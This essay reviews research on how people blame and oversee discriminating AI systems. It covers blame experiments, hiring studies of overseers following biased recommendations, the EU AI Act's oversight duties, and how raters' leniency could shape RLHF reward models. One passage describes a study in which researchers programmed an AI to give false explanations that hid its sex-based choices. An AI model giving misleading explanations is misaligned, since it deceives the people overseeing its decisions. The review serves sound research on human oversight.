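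Lima and colleagues conclude that discrimination made no difference to blame of the AI system, which is right if the comparison is with a system that gave no reason. Compared with an innocent reason, discrimination raised blame of the AI by 0.50 points in the first experiment and 0.67 in the second, but did not raise it in the third. Only the second increase was statistically significant. The average *d* is about 0.14, so discrimination may have a small effect on blame of the AI, but its effect on blame of the developer is about four times as large.

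Participants also disagreed widely about how much to blame the AI, which the averages don't show. The standard deviation of its blame ratings was usually above 2, the value expected if participants had picked numbers from 0 to 6 at random. Many participants must have given ratings near 0 or near 6.

None of the three experiments included a human decision-maker, so they can't show that people blame a discriminating machine less than a discriminating person. The researchers acknowledge that the hiring story is unrealistic, because no company would let its software announce that it had rejected someone for being a woman. The announcement might also suggest that a developer wrote the rule on purpose. The third experiment partly answers this objection, because it concerned kidney disease, where doctors do sometimes use race in decisions, and the overall pattern was the same.

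### Whether blame moves or disappears

Participants explained their ratings in a sentence or two. In each experiment, between 37% and 44% of them mentioned the developer or user when explaining how much they blamed the AI. These people blamed the AI about a point less than everyone else did, and blamed the developer and the user each 0.24 to 0.45 points more. In a simple sum of the ratings, the added blame for the developer and user equals about two thirds of the reduction in blame for the AI.

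This suggests that most of the blame moves and some disappears. But the calculation is rough, because a point of blame for a machine may not equal a point for a company, and several of the increases could be due to chance. It also compares people who think differently about AI, and those who mention the developer may differ in other ways too.

The researchers then read and sorted the explanations. Of the 993 participants whose explanations they could use, 174 rejected the idea of blaming a machine and gave it almost no blame. Another 417 cited the machine's part in the decision and blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. A statistical model that included the explanations accounted for 44% of the variation in blame of the AI, compared with 3% for a model without them.

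Lima and colleagues take this as evidence that people first decide whether a machine can be blamed at all. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is partly circular, since someone who has just given a machine no blame will naturally explain that machines can't be blamed. In the third experiment, the researchers tried to change these beliefs by telling some participants that the system had learned to make decisions without explicit rules. This barely changed how autonomous the system seemed and had no clear effect on blame.

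Compared with other participants, those who held the machine responsible blamed its developer slightly more, by about 0.33 points, and blamed the user about the same amount. These results don't support the common fear that AI systems will absorb blame that belongs to the people who made them. However, participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they didn't have to choose between them, as someone with time to write only one complaint would.

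Lima and colleagues worry that algorithmic discrimination could help normalise harmful stereotypes. If blame signals commitment to a norm, people who don't blame a machine more when it discriminates fail to send that signal. They cite work by Bigman and colleagues reporting that people are more likely to endorse stereotypes after an algorithm makes an unfair decision. But the participants in Lima and colleagues' experiments did object to the discrimination, by calling the decision unfair and blaming the developer. The experiments didn't measure whether anyone's stereotypes changed, so the worry remains a hypothesis.

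### Organisations that rely on an algorithm

To measure properly how blame shifts, a study needs a human decision-maker for comparison. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered survey experiment with such a comparison, conducted with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants did not hold a public body less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person. The sample was large enough that a reduction the size of the outrage deficit would almost certainly have shown up.

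This result is compatible with weaker outrage at algorithms, because people can be less angry at a program than at an official but still hold an agency to the same standard whether it uses the program or employs the official. Bigman and colleagues' results on anger at companies were more mixed.

Participants in the Dutch experiment held the public body more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when the algorithm came from outside. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could therefore weaken accountability. Replacing an official with a program doesn't help an agency avoid blame, but buying the program instead of building it may, even though the women or minorities whom the program treats badly are harmed just as much.

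*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) found that using an AI can shift responsibility to the organisation that uses it. In three of the book's stories, a company commissions an advertisement from either a human marketer or an AI marketing system, and the result causes public outrage. Participants held the company more responsible when an AI had designed the advertisement, and were more inclined to think it should answer to the public. Managers who delegate to a person can let that person take the blame if things go wrong, but they lose this protection, which the researchers compare to a firewall, when they delegate to an AI. The advertisements were offensive rather than discriminatory, but the result fits the Dutch one in that using a machine did not reduce the blame placed on the organisation.

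### Intentions and outcomes

Hidalgo and colleagues ran dozens of experiments of this kind with 5,904 Americans, and they summarise the results by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If that is right, how much people condemn a machine compared with a human should depend on how deliberate the discrimination looks. A manager who excludes women through an oversight can plead that she didn't mean to, but people wouldn't excuse a program on those grounds. Accidental discrimination might therefore provoke more condemnation, not less, when it comes from a machine.

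The slogan summarises a statistical model of how wrong participants thought each action was:

wrongness = constant + b₁ × harm + b₂ × intention + b₃ × harm × intention

All the ratings run from 0 to 1. The last term allows harm to count for more when an action seems intentional, so the total effect of going from no harm to the greatest harm is b₁ + b₃ × intention. In the version of the model that ignores differences between individual participants, this comes to:

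- machines: 0.345 + 0.303 × intention
- humans: 0.182 + 0.513 × intention

When an action seems unintentional, harm adds 0.35 to the wrongness of a machine's action and 0.18 to the wrongness of a human's. When it seems fully intentional, harm adds 0.65 for the machine and 0.70 for the human. The two effects are equal at a perceived intention of about 0.78. Hidalgo and colleagues likewise report that people judged machines more harshly than humans, except when harm and intention were both very high, where they judged humans more harshly.

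The model also shows that the slogan oversimplifies. Harm alone explained more than 40% of the variation in judgements of both humans and machines, while intention alone explained 2% at most. Intention affects judgements of humans mainly by making harm seem worse, and it has a weaker effect of the same kind on judgements of machines. Like the mediation analyses of outrage, the model is weakened by having the same people rate harm, intention and wrongness, and the researchers admit that it rests on a "heroic assumption".

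Twelve stories dealt directly with discrimination. In some, an audit reveals that a manager or an algorithm has treated Hispanic, African American or Asian people unfairly in hiring, university admissions or pay. In others, it reveals that police officers or police robots have detained innocent people from these groups. Participants thought the humans had acted more intentionally than the machines and were more responsible. They also judged the humans' actions worse in several stories, especially those about admissions decisions that disadvantaged African American and Hispanic applicants, but the differences in moral judgement were small.

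So people condemned discrimination only slightly less when it came from a machine. Hidalgo and colleagues interpret this in two ways that are in tension. In their chapter on bias, they argue that the small differences mean people judge unfair treatment by its outcome, whoever is responsible. In their summary, they say that people are harsher on humans in unfair situations mostly because they see more intention. Both could be partly true, but if people judged humans by their intentions, a clear gap in perceived intention should have produced a larger gap in moral judgement.

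The stories also don't test the case where the reversal should occur. A hiring manager who "never selects" Hispanic candidates, even when they are as qualified as everyone else, doesn't seem to have made an innocent mistake. A fairer test would use a manager or program that rewards something apparently neutral, such as the verbs that Amazon's tool favoured, and so disadvantages women without anyone intending it. Mok and colleagues' loan experiment comes closer, because participants read nothing about the predictor's motives. They judged the statistical model more harshly, as the outcome theory predicts, but intolerance of visible mistakes would explain this equally well.

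Lima and colleagues' hospital experiments offer some independent support for the slogan. Changing the system's reason from innocent to discriminatory had little effect on how much participants blamed the AI. Changing the outcome from treatment to death raised blame of the AI by 0.60 points in one experiment and 0.80 in the other. It also raised blame of the hospital by about 0.8 points and of the developer by less than 0.5. The researchers suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. A developer can shape the reasons behind a system's decisions, whereas a hospital decides whether to rely on the system and what happens to the patients.

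An overseer who thinks this way might respond more strongly to evidence that rejected women lost jobs they deserved than to evidence that the program penalises a particular word. But the program's designers would find the evidence about the word more useful.

### Explaining where the bias came from

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, participants didn't usually learn how the system had come to discriminate. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025), some of the 716 American participants read that a hiring algorithm had learned from past human decisions. Others also read that it would perpetuate any biases in those decisions. In every version, an investigation found that the algorithm scored Black applicants lower than similarly qualified white ones.

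The explanations had no detectable effect on fairness ratings or trust, even though they raised agreement that algorithms perpetuate human biases by 0.60 and 0.76 points on a seven-point scale. But participants already thought the algorithm was unfair, which left limited room for the explanations to lower their opinion of it.

The explanations did change whom participants blamed. Without an explanation or historical background, participants blamed the developer most (5.7 out of 7), then the company (4.9) and the algorithm (3.9). When they knew that the algorithm had learned from past human decisions, they blamed the developer less (5.0) and the company more (5.3). Participants may have pictured a programmer writing discriminatory rules until they learned that the prejudice could have come from earlier recruiters. Training overseers to understand machine learning might therefore change whom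 they blame without making them more critical of the system.

Among participants not given the historical background, those who read that the algorithm would perpetuate biases agreed more strongly, by about half a point, that it should not score applicants. This hints that telling people about the bias could do more, but the researchers don't emphasise the result, and with so many comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

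Half the participants also read two paragraphs about the history of discrimination against Black job applicants in the United States. White participants who read them tended to see the algorithm as less fair, while participants from other racial groups saw it as fairer. Both groups still thought it unfair on average. Lima and colleagues suggest that reminding people from minorities of human prejudice made the algorithm look better by comparison. That would fit the European survey on public-sector hiring. Reading the history also increased blame of the company by 0.43 points among participants who had read no explanation of the algorithm.

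People also disagree about which patterns deserve blame. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people, one about hiring and the other about bail. Some participants read about a "discriminatory" algorithm that favoured historically privileged groups, some about a "fair" one that treated equally qualified people alike, and some about an "affirmative" one that favoured historically marginalised groups. Participants decided for themselves which groups were privileged or marginalised.

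People of every political leaning and background approved of the fair algorithm and condemned the discriminatory one, but they disagreed about the affirmative algorithm. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the fair algorithm, while conservatives rated it as badly as the discriminatory one. In bail decisions, racial minorities liked it and the racial majority didn't. Lima and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalised. Telling participants that the system was unjust didn't resolve it.

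A developer who corrects a screening program by raising women's scores may therefore receive complaints from some overseers and thanks from others, even though both groups would see the same shortlist and say they oppose discrimination.

### What an overseer would report

We can only infer how an overseer would act on her blame. Suppose a recruiter discovers that her screening program marks down graduates of women's colleges, and she blames the developer. She would probably describe the fault in the program rather than list the women who should have been on today's shortlist. That could be very useful, because the developer can remove the cause, while the recruiter can only correct one list at a time. But if she complains to the developer and approves the list anyway, the women it wrongly excludes still lose out.

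Whom an employee blames for a program's bias will probably depend on what she knows. If her employer bought the program, she can easily blame the supplier, and complaining about a supplier carries little risk for her. If she knows that the program learned from her own company's past decisions, she has more reason to blame her employer, which is much riskier to complain about. Better information could therefore help her identify the source of the bias more accurately but make her less likely to report it.

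A rater comparing two chatbot answers has less choice about where to place blame. If she can only record which answer is better, she can't report that the developer trained the model badly. She can mark the biased answer down even though she doesn't think text can be at fault, or she can judge it only on accuracy and tone, in which case the developer can't tell that she noticed the bias.

Blaming the developer can also make it easier for overseers to overlook their own part. In all three 2023 experiments, participants thought the developer and the user had a greater duty than the AI to make sure the decision was correct. The user in those stories is the overseer's employer, a company or a hospital. Among the 194 participants who focused on how the system was used, some wrote that humans should still have been reviewing its decisions. These participants tended to blame the user more and the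 developer less. A recruiter who reports the developer but lets the shortlist through may feel that she has done her job, but they would hold her partly responsible.

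## Whether overseers override biased recommendations

An overseer who blames the developer for a biased recommendation still has to change the decision to help a rejected applicant. Several experiments have tested whether people do this by giving them recommendations from a biased AI and recording whom they chose. Their choices generally moved towards the AI's bias, though by very different amounts. However, a study of working recruiters found that they made an AI's shortlists fairer.

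Overseers can err in two opposite ways. An overseer prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, would let a discriminatory recommendation through. One prone to algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice even when it is good, might reject that recommendation, but she would also reject fair ones and could decide based on her own prejudices instead.

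### When people know that the AI discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested both possibilities on people who make such decisions at work. Its study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

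528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and in a separate game they decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals, acting as employers or lenders, then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Their pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved, or how much one had repaid.

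One group of 460 professionals chose without help. Another 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that it took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed them how much weight it gave each trait, so these participants didn't have to discover the bias themselves.

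Despite the warning, participants followed the generic AI as often as the other group followed the fair one. Professionals who chose without help tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such tendency, and those who used the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians.

The professionals overrode many recommendations, but they overrode the AI that discriminated about as often as the one that didn't. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was about zero.

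Participants overrode so many recommendations that Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even when the AI graded the first applicant two points above the second, participants chose the first only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

Advice with so little influence could still produce discrimination if it consistently favors the same group. Suppose an employer chooses between an equally good man and woman in each of 100 pairs, and the AI raises the man's chance of being chosen from 50% to 55%. On average, the employer chooses 55 men and 45 women, so a woman's chance is 82% of a man's. Over 12 pairs, the same advice adds less than one man on average, which no participant could detect by looking back at her own choices.

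Before the choices began, the researchers asked the professionals what kinds of applicant they favoured. Their choices also tended to follow these preferences, even with the fair AI. Gaudeul and colleagues rightly conclude that participants partly overrode the fair AI to suit their own discriminatory preferences. But these preferences had about the same influence in all three groups, so the fair AI neither weakened nor strengthened their effect. The effects of the AI's recommendations and of people's own preferences seem to have added together.

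Some participants may also have understood the warning and decided to ignore it. The generic AI was more accurate than the fair one in the researchers' checks (about 91% against 85%), so rejecting its advice for fairness could cost money. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

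### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

People followed a biased AI much more closely in an experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*. The researchers analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people in the United States, most of whom had little or no experience of hiring. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. All the candidates were men. Two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group, with race signalled by names and memberships of student and heritage associations. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him.

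For each job, the researchers picked four work histories that other people had rated similarly for quality. Participants made their first decision alone and the next three with a simulated AI. In one of the three, the AI recommended one candidate of each race. In another, it was moderately biased, at rates mostly taken from tests of real language models. In the remaining one, it was severely biased, recommending both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

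The table shows the estimated share of decisions in which participants chose both white candidates and only one of the other two.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| No racial bias | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 25% | 23% |
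| Severe bias against white candidates | 9% | 14% |

With moderate bias, participants' choices didn't differ significantly from the AI's. They tempered only the severe bias, by between 9 and 15 percentage points.

Participants had to leave out one of the four qualified candidates, and 90% of the time they left out someone the AI hadn't recommended. Under severe bias towards white candidates in high-status jobs, a white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and a candidate of the other race about 55%. Without the AI, each had about a 75% chance. The effect on the candidates is smaller than "90% agreement" suggests, but it is still very large.

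Several differences could explain why this AI had so much more influence than the Joint Research Centre's. Wilson and colleagues gave participants no warning and said they wanted to know whether the AI's recommendations resembled people's and saved time. Their candidates were also about equally good, so following the AI didn't seem to mean choosing a worse one, and it was easier than rereading four similar résumés under time pressure.

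Some participants said afterwards that the AI's recommendations had not been important to them, but biased recommendations could still sway their choices. Severe bias that matched familiar racial stereotypes shifted these choices by only about 4 percentage points, while severe bias in the opposite direction shifted them by about 49. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the familiar bias was more obvious. This fits the pay-raise experiment, where people were slightly more likely to flag decisions that followed a familiar pattern. Wilson and colleagues' analysis was exploratory, though, and people may be poor judges of what influenced them.

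Wilson and colleagues also tested whether taking an implicit association test could reduce bias in people's choices. In this test, people sort words and pictures as quickly as they can, and researchers infer from their speed how strongly each person associates, say, white people with high status. Participants who took the test before choosing candidates made less stereotypical choices than those who took it afterwards. For high-status jobs, for example, their preference for Black candidates was 13 percentage points higher.

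Wilson and colleagues suggest that such tests could make people more resilient to biased AI, but their evidence is weak. The overall pattern was statistically significant (*p* = .006), but none of the individual comparisons was. The pattern also covers all the decisions, including those made without an AI, and they report no significant sign that the test weakened the AI's influence in particular. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices either. Perhaps taking it just alerted participants that the research was about race. Less stereotypical choices also aren't always fairer. In the comparison of white and Asian candidates, most of the change came from a 13-point fall in preference for Asian candidates in low-status jobs.

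### Recruiters at work

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied what recruiters did in their ordinary work. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact promising people about vacancies. Since 2023, an AI has shown them 100 recommended candidates at the start of each job, which they can examine or skip. Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. For each group of candidates they calculated a parity ratio:

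parity ratio = share of women selected ÷ share of men selected

A ratio of 1 means that women and men in the database were equally likely to be selected. A common American rule of thumb is that anything below 0.8 is unacceptable. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the interview chances under severe bias imply a ratio of 0.58 between candidates of the disfavoured race and white candidates.

| Who was selected | Parity ratio |
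|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| People whom recruiters contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| People whom recruiters contacted after skipping the list | 0.81 |
| Everyone whom recruiters contacted after examining the list | 0.85 |

Recruiters who examined the list usually then searched the database themselves, and the candidates they found that way had the highest ratio, 0.88. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce fairer results than either alone.

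The evidence for that conclusion is mixed, because recruiters chose when to use the list. The AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 in the jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.70 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 in the jobs where they didn't. Recruiters had no influence on those recommendations, so the difference of about 0.03 probably comes from the jobs themselves. That difference could account for most of the 0.04 by which recruiters who used the list outperformed those who didn't. The improvement from the AI's top recommendations to the recruiters' picks is more convincing, because both sets of selections are for the same jobs.

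Even that improvement doesn't show that recruiters noticed discrimination. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs, birth dates and gender, so a recruiter could not easily have seen that the list favoured men. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps subconsciously. A simpler possibility is that recruiters' criteria differed from the AI's and happened to favour men less. The ratio also compares women and men across the whole database, not only those qualified for a particular job, so some of the remaining gap may reflect who had the relevant training.

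The Danish results conflict less with the experiments than they first appear to, because the two make different comparisons. Kaya and Bogers' strongest result is that people improved on the AI's selections, while Gaudeul and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues showed that people chose worse with a biased AI than they would have without one. Both can happen at once. The professionals who mostly ignored the generic AI must have hired more women than the AI would have, but fewer than they would have hired on their own. The improvement over the AI's selections should reassure an employer choosing between a program with an overseer and one without, but not an employer thinking of giving a biased program to recruiters who now work unaided.

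### Explanations as a remedy

An overseer might resist a biased recommendation if she could see the reasons for it. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a decision. Participants imagined they were hiring managers and chose one candidate from each of 60 pairs. They judged the first 20 pairs without an AI, the next 20 with its recommendations, and the last 20 without it. Each profile had a photograph and scores for experience, references, soft skills and education.

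When a pair contained a man and a woman, the AI always recommended the man to some participants and the woman to others. About half the participants in each group also read an explanation, for example that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education had been better.

Participants followed the AI about 70% of the time, and the explanations made no significant difference. Only 8 of the 294 participants mentioned systematic bias, although the AI had recommended the same sex in all 14 mixed pairs. More may have noticed it, since the question was optional and only asked whether they had noticed anything about the tool. In the experiment with Turkish and German applicants, participants were asked directly about favouritism, and far more reported it.

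The explanations were also false. The AI chose by sex whenever it could, so a better education would not have helped candidate B. The researchers had programmed it to find a score on which the rejected candidate was weaker and present that as the reason. An overseer who suspects discrimination needs to rule out innocent reasons for a decision, and each of these explanations gave one. A commercial program could mislead people in the same way if it cited a real difference between two candidates that hadn't determined its choice.

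The explanations did seem to affect people's choices after the AI's recommendations stopped. In the last 20 pairs, participants who had seen only recommendations shifted towards the sex the AI had favoured, while those who had also seen explanations shifted towards the other sex. Kuhl and Bush think the explanations may have provoked a reaction against the AI. Favouring the other sex in response would still be a bias. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = .003), but it comes from just 130 people in four groups, because the researchers could only use participants who had judged evenly matched candidates both before and after the AI's recommendations.

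In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole in three conditions: alone, with an AI's advice, and with advice plus a chart showing how biased the AI was and which features contributed to the bias. The advice and charts were simulated, and the advice was balanced across races and sexes, so participants had no actual bias to resist. They followed the advice 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that wasn't significant.

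Daish and colleagues nevertheless report that the chart made decisions fairer. For each participant, they calculated the gap between accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates, regardless of which was higher. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with advice, and 11.1 with advice and the chart.

But participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and chance alone produces smaller gaps when there are more decisions. In the first condition, someone deciding alone judged four Black candidates and four white ones. If she got three right in one group and two in the other, she would have a 25-point gap without any prejudice. For a person who is right 60% of the time whatever the candidate's race, chance would produce average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions. The reported gaps are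 no larger, so they provide no evidence that participants were biased to begin with or that the chart helped. The researchers say a simulation beforehand found no significant problem with the unequal numbers of decisions, but these figures suggest there was one.

Charts and explanations might still help if they were accurate and an overseer could act on them. Participants in the parole experiment correctly identified the amount of bias shown in the chart about 65% of the time and its direction about 60%. They also found the system significantly harder to use with the chart. A recruiter with a hundred applications may not study such a chart for long.

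### What European law expects of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and apparently the first that any EU law has named.

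The Joint Research Centre's results give reason to doubt that awareness will be enough. The researchers had told participants that this particular AI could lead them to discriminate, which is more specific than a warning that people tend to over-rely on machines. Participants would also have done better by relying more on both AIs. A general warning about over-reliance could make such people reject more advice from a fair system as well as a biased one. Their problem is telling good advice from bad (sensitivity, in signal-detection terms), whereas the warning would change how readily they reject advice (their criterion).

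The Act also divides responsibility in a way that may not match the causes of the problem. The provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, while the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign competent people to oversee it. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias depends on motivation and organisation as well as on a system's design. A developer can do little about a manager who rewards recruiters for clearing their queue. Enforcement will also be difficult, because proving that an overseer relied too heavily on a system usually requires knowing what the right decision was.

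A regulator could avoid some of these difficulties by judging oversight by its results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) describes oversight as effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. By that standard, the Danish recruiters' oversight was effective even though they couldn't see anyone's gender, but oversight is ineffective when a recruiter reads a warning and approves the same shortlist anyway.

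There is still time to work this out. An amendment to the Act has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Comparing a biased AI with a biased colleague

These studies give good reason to worry about human oversight, but they don't show that people oversee an AI less well than they oversee a person, because none of them included a biased human adviser. Gaudeul and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues compared a biased AI with an unbiased one and with no advice. Kuhl and Bush compared people's choices before and after they used the AI, and Daish and colleagues had participants decide alone as well as with the AI. Kaya and Bogers compared recruiters with a program. If a colleague had put stars next to the same résumés, Wilson and colleagues'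 participants might have followed her 90% of the time too.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) does make this comparison, though not for discrimination. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. An earlier group had called 53% of such sets sad, although only 50% were. An AI trained on that group's answers exaggerated their slight bias, calling 65% of sets sad.

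New participants then judged 300 sets each. After every judgement, they saw another answer and could change their own. The answer came from either the AI or other people, and the researchers varied the label separately, so some participants thought the AI's answers came from a person and others thought people's answers came from an AI. Each of the four groups had 50 participants. The table shows how often participants changed their answer after a disagreement.

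| Actual source of the answer | Labelled as an AI | Labelled as a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 33% | 17% |
| Other people | 32% | 11% |

People deferred more when they believed a recommendation came from an AI, whether or not it did. On average, the AI label raised the rate by about 18 percentage points, while the actual source changed it by only about 3.

Participants also picked up the AI's bias. In the judgements they made before seeing its answer, those who knew they were working with an AI called 56% of sets sad, up from 50% before they started working with it. Those who knowingly worked with other people hardly changed. The label's effect on this learned bias is less certain than its effect on changed answers, because it grew as the experiment went on but wasn't significant overall.

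We can't safely assume that the same thing would happen in hiring, with people overriding a biased AI less often than an equally biased colleague. People can reasonably think that a computer is better than a person at averaging 12 faces in half a second, but it is much less obvious that it can judge who would make a good nurse. Kaya and Bogers cite research by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from an AI. Recruiters might therefore override a biased AI more often than an equally biased colleague.

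Glickman and Sharot found that an AI can influence judgements about social groups. They showed participants pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. But the experiment had no version in which people believed a human had chosen the pictures, so it can't show whether the AI label mattered.

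Wilson and colleagues' task could provide the missing comparison if the instructions told half the participants that the recommendations came from an AI and half that they came from an experienced recruiter. If people followed the AI's severely biased recommendations 90% of the time and the recruiter's 80% of the time, about 200 participants per label, each making one decision, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would also need fair recommendations under both labels to show whether people defer to the AI about everything or are specifically worse at rejecting its biased advice.

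Deference to the machine would be a different problem from weaker outrage and would need a different solution. An overseer could be as angry about discrimination by a machine as by a person and still approve a machine's biased shortlist, because she assumes it reflects something about the candidates that she missed.

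## What weaker condemnation would do to human-feedback training

Developers use human ratings to train language models, so raters who are more forgiving of bias because it comes from an AI could train models to give some biased answers. A recruiter who approves a biased shortlist harms the applicants for one job, but a trained model may repeat the same bias to millions of people. How likely raters are to have this effect depends on the kind of leniency they show and on how developers use the ratings in training.

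### How ratings become a reward model

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Developers then use people's judgements to make its answers more helpful and less harmful. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, this takes four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A rater picks the better one.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on a large number of these choices. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, which should be higher for answers that raters would prefer.
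4. The developer adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) also describes a shortcut called direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has some value *u* to raters, and that the bigger the difference in value, the more reliably they pick the better answer:

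P(rater prefers B to A) = σ(u_B − u_A), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two answers are equally good, the difference is 0 and raters choose B half the time. If B is better by 0.2, they choose it 55% of the time, and if B is better by 2, they choose it 88% of the time.

Nobody observes *u* directly, so the reward model has to estimate it from the choices. For each comparison, the training procedure calculates a penalty:

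penalty = −ln σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer)

The penalty is large when the reward model gave the rejected answer a much higher score. The procedure adjusts the reward model in small steps to reduce the average penalty. If raters choose B over A in 55% of similar comparisons, the average is lowest when B's score is higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2, which is the difference in value that produced those choices. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the penalty, because it depends only on the difference between them.

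When developers then train the language model on these scores, they usually restrain it with a second penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A number called β sets how strong the restraint is. In theory, the best the language model can do under this arrangement is to change the odds of writing B rather than A as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^((score of B − score of A) ÷ β)

With a small β, a slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model.

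### The argument that leniency reaches the model

The direct way to find out whether raters' leniency matters would be to train two models on ratings that differ only in what the raters believed about the source. No published experiment appears to have done this. The worry rests instead on a chain of premises:

- People condemn bias less when it comes from an AI.
- Raters react to outputs as the participants in those experiments did.
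- Weaker condemnation changes the ratings they give.
- Changed ratings change the model.

The evidence that people condemn AI bias less is reasonably good for stories about hiring, where AI bias provokes about a third of a standard deviation less outrage than human bias. Cui's *Blame the Bot?* reports a similar pattern among 224 people who read about racially biased hiring decisions made by either a person, "Tod Smith", or an AI, "TodSMith". They blamed the person more than the AI, especially when the bias was blatant and included racial slurs. They also blamed the people who trained the AI more when the AI made the biased decisions.

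People don't always react more mildly to chatbots. In *The AI Double Standard*, an immoral act did more to make participants attribute negative moral agency (roughly, the capacity to do wrong) to a chatbot than to a human assistant. But it did more to reduce how much they saw the human as capable of doing good and as deserving moral concern.

In *AI can be cyberbullying perpetrators*, Pei, Wang and Chua (2025) showed 363 people a pair of sexist, racist or otherwise abusive messages, one by a person and one by a language model, without saying which was which. Participants judged the AI's messages to be at least as harmful as the human ones. But many participants mistook the AI's messages for human writing, so the result reflects the wording of the messages rather than how people react when they know a machine wrote them.

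### How a rater's job differs from the experiments

Unlike the people who read about AeonTech, raters follow written instructions, judge text rather than a hiring decision, and usually know that an AI wrote everything they rate.

The instructions given to raters should weaken the effect of any leniency. If they tell a rater to fail every answer that presents a stereotype as fact, she only has to recognise the stereotype, even if she feels nothing about it. This seems possible, since the Norwegian technology workers were less outraged by a program than by a person but showed no detectable difference in the remedies they wanted. Rules also work best on blatant bias, such as slurs, where Cui found the largest gap in blame.

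Rules help less when a rater has to choose the better of two answers overall. She may have to decide whether a detailed answer with a mildly sexist aside is better than a thin answer without one. Few instructions could settle every such case, so her choice depends partly on how bad she thinks the aside is.

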